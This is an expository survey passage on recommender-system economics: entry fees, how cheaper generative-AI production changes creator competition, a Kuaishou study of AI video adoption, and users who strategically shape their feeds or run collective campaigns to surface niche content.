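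Under proportional pay, this test can exclude a newcomer who could produce excellent work at a much lower cost than the one it admits. Suppose two newcomers face the same two creators. An item of quality q costs the first newcomer 0.5q + 5q² to make and the second 1.5q + 0.1q². A perfect item (q = 1) would cost the first 5.5 and the second only 1.6. But only the first enters, because the first can profit from an item of quality 0.04, while the second would lose money at every level of quality.

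Zhu and colleagues consider an entry fee that the platform returns through the prizes. In their example, three creators have costs equal to quality, and the top two share the reward equally. Charging each creator 0.5 and adding the money to the prizes raises the expected quality of the best item from 0.45 to 0.60. The fee doesn't keep anyone out here, because even last place gets 0.5 back. It improves quality by turning equal prizes into a winner-takes-all contest. The platform could do this without a fee if it controlled the prizes itself, but Zhu and colleagues propose fees because advertisers and sponsors may set part of the reward.

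Under proportional pay, a fee does drive creators away, starting with those who make the worst items. In a simulation with 30 creators, any fee reduced the combined quality of all items. As the fee increased, measures that give more weight to the best items rose at first and then fell. These results assume that everyone can observe quality and that creators don't have to learn how the market works.

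### When production costs fall

Tools that generate text, images and video reduce the cost of making an item. The table uses the formulas from earlier examples to show how some results change if all production costs fall to a tenth of their previous level.

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on quality under LinHedge, round 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Highest standard under PunishHedge, ten creators | 0.30 | 0.95 |
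| Items published by two creators who compete on volume, temperature 1 | 4.7 | 47 |
| Average value to the user in the same case | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Cheaper production helps users if creators choose the quality of their items. Quality under LinHedge still falls to zero as the learning rate approaches zero, but it starts from a higher level. If creators instead choose how much to publish, they respond to cheaper production by making ten times as many items, and the user's average value doesn't change. Cheaper production also weakens protections that rely on posting taking effort. Under Liu and Ho's milder rule, for example, even a few guaranteed showings would make a weak item worth posting.

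*Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) models human creators who compete with an AI system that learns from their work. Users divide their attention in proportion to how much each side produces, adjusted for quality. If total attention is fixed and the AI produces as much as all the humans combined, it takes half of the attention. If a creator's costs also rise with the square of output, human output falls by 29%.

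Yao and colleagues prove that, in a large market, AI competition changes total human output by at most a constant factor, however much demand grows, which they see as a sign that humans and AI can coexist. But the constant depends on how efficiently the AI uses human work. With the cost and traffic settings from the paper's simulations, the theorem's upper and lower limits differ by a factor of 2.7 when the efficiency parameter is 1 and by a factor of 9.1 when it is 10. In the second case, the theorem allows AI competition to cut human output by almost 90%. In the simulations, both human output and creators' total income fell as the AI improved.

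In another version of the model, every creator chooses between making their own work and using AI at no cost. With one topic and some conditions on how fast AI and traffic grow, there is an equilibrium in which the creators with the highest costs switch to AI and the most efficient ones keep making their own work. More creators switch if the AI improves or if the number of creators grows faster than the audience. In simulations, the remaining human creators produced and earned more on average because they had fewer human rivals.

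With several topics, there may be no equilibrium. In Yao and colleagues' example, one creator switches to AI and a second responds by working less. The AI then has less human work to learn from, so the first creator goes back to making their own work. This gives the second a reason to try AI, and the cycle repeats with the roles reversed.

That cycle depends on the assumption that AI gets worse as soon as humans produce less, which would not hold for a system that kept what it had already learned. *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (2024) models creators over time and reaches the bleaker conclusion that, in some domains, human work on each topic eventually stops. Creators in those domains can only try to delay that point and earn as much as possible before it comes.

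*Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports data from a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users. Several of the researchers work for the video company Kuaishou. In early 2024, the platform introduced its own AI video tool in a channel about local life. Between June 2024 and May 2025, about 35% of the channel's active creators adopted the tool, and AI videos made up about 30% of the content.

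The researchers compared 2,497 new adopters with similar creators who didn't use the tool. Over two months, adopters typically published four more videos but got about the same total views. The share of views that lasted beyond a set minimum was 7.6 percentage points lower for AI videos than for similar human-made ones, and the share watched to the end was 2.7 points lower. The typical difference in watch time was only 0.2 seconds.

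Shi and colleagues compared the supply of AI videos with viewers' preference for them, measuring both relative to human-made videos. Relative supply was mostly between 0.55 and 0.70, and relative preference was mostly between 0.30 and 0.40. Relative supply was more than 1.5 times relative preference on most of the 61 days.

The feed partly offset this imbalance. AI videos typically got 59 fewer showings than similar human-made ones over 31 days and reached 90% of their exposure two days sooner. When the supply of AI videos rose, the typical new AI video got less exposure soon afterwards. This could happen even if the feed didn't penalise AI, because if viewers want only so many of these videos, each one gets fewer views as their number grows. Viewers' average engagement per video stayed about the same as the supply of AI videos increased.

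These results fit the prediction that creators compete on volume when content is easy to produce. They are weaker evidence that the tool caused the increase, because creators chose whether to adopt it, and adopters may already have planned to publish more. Comparing adopters with other creators also cannot show whether human-made output fell, since both groups face the same competition from AI videos. The study also measures preference by viewing behaviour, which has the same limits as in other studies of engagement.

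### Users who know their clicks train the feed

The models for creators assume that clicks and watch time show what users like. But users may skip something they like because they don't want more of it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) gives the example of two users who enjoy a cat video on Instagram equally but leave different records because they have different beliefs about the feed. A user who thinks the feed tracks watch time might stop the video early. A user who thinks it tracks only likes might watch to the end without pressing "like".

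Such behaviour can help the platform as well as the user. In an example from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), a user enjoys a few comedies that are unlike the rest of what they watch. If the user clicks on these, the platform misjudges their tastes and recommends worse videos. If the user skips them, both the user and the platform do better in the long run. Skipping them makes the platform's data less accurate about individual videos but leads to better recommendations.

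Strategic users weaken the link between making a good item and getting future exposure. A comedian may lose exposure because viewers avoid clicking on videos they enjoy. Strategic users can also discourage creators from gaming the system. If some viewers closed the padded tap-repair video at once to avoid seeing more like it, its average watch time would fall below nine minutes. But about 78% of viewers would have to do this to bring the average down to the useful video's two minutes, and each of them would miss the answer at the end.

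It is unclear how common such planning is. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that most users will choose whatever they like best at the time, though some may act on their beliefs about how the feed works. Other researchers assume that users plan ahead. Fedorova and colleagues cite a 2023 model by Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, which has one strategic user facing a feed and focuses on unfair equilibria. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), many users each commit to a way of behaving, and the platform then chooses its best response. This reverses the order in the models of creators, where the platform commits first.

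Users can also try to change what other people see. In a survey of 100 platform users, Fedorova and colleagues found that 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence someone else's feed. Some campaigns ask people to engage with creators thought to be suppressed by the feed. Such campaigns can work because feeds use some users' reactions to predict what others will like.

Suppose 90 users give a popular item a score of 1 and a niche item 0, while 10 users do the reverse. A feed with limited data keeps only the strongest patterns in these scores, measuring each pattern's strength by its singular value. Because each group likes only its own item, this value is the square root of the group's size, or about 9.5 for the majority and 3.2 for the minority. If the feed drops patterns weaker than 4, it learns nothing about the minority's tastes and shows them the popular item.

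Now suppose 45 majority users act as if the niche item were worth 0.8 to them. The weaker of the two patterns now has a strength of 4.5, so the feed keeps it and shows the niche item to the ten users who want it. The 45 helpers still see the popular item because they score it higher. If they had acted as if the niche item were worth 0.5, the strength would have been only 3.8 and the campaign would have failed. At 1.2, the feed would have shown the niche item to the helpers too.

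Fedorova and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under certain conditions, a campaign can improve some users' recommendations without making anyone's worse. It also benefits the platform, whether the platform values accurate recommendations or total engagement.

Researchers tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where people record the books they read. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, then trained it again on data in which 80% of mainstream readers supported ten niche books and their authors. Recommendations improved significantly for the readers who wanted niche books, and overall accuracy hardly changed. However, a real campaign would rarely attract 80% of mainstream readers.

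The creators in this test didn't change what they wrote. If they could adapt their work, campaigns might make niche work more worthwhile, since a creator would no longer depend on a small audience for the feed to learn that demand exists. But the feed can't easily distinguish a campaign for neglected work from bots promoting a poor item, or from a group that attacks a rival with bad reviews. Fedorova and colleagues suggest using their model to study these cases too.
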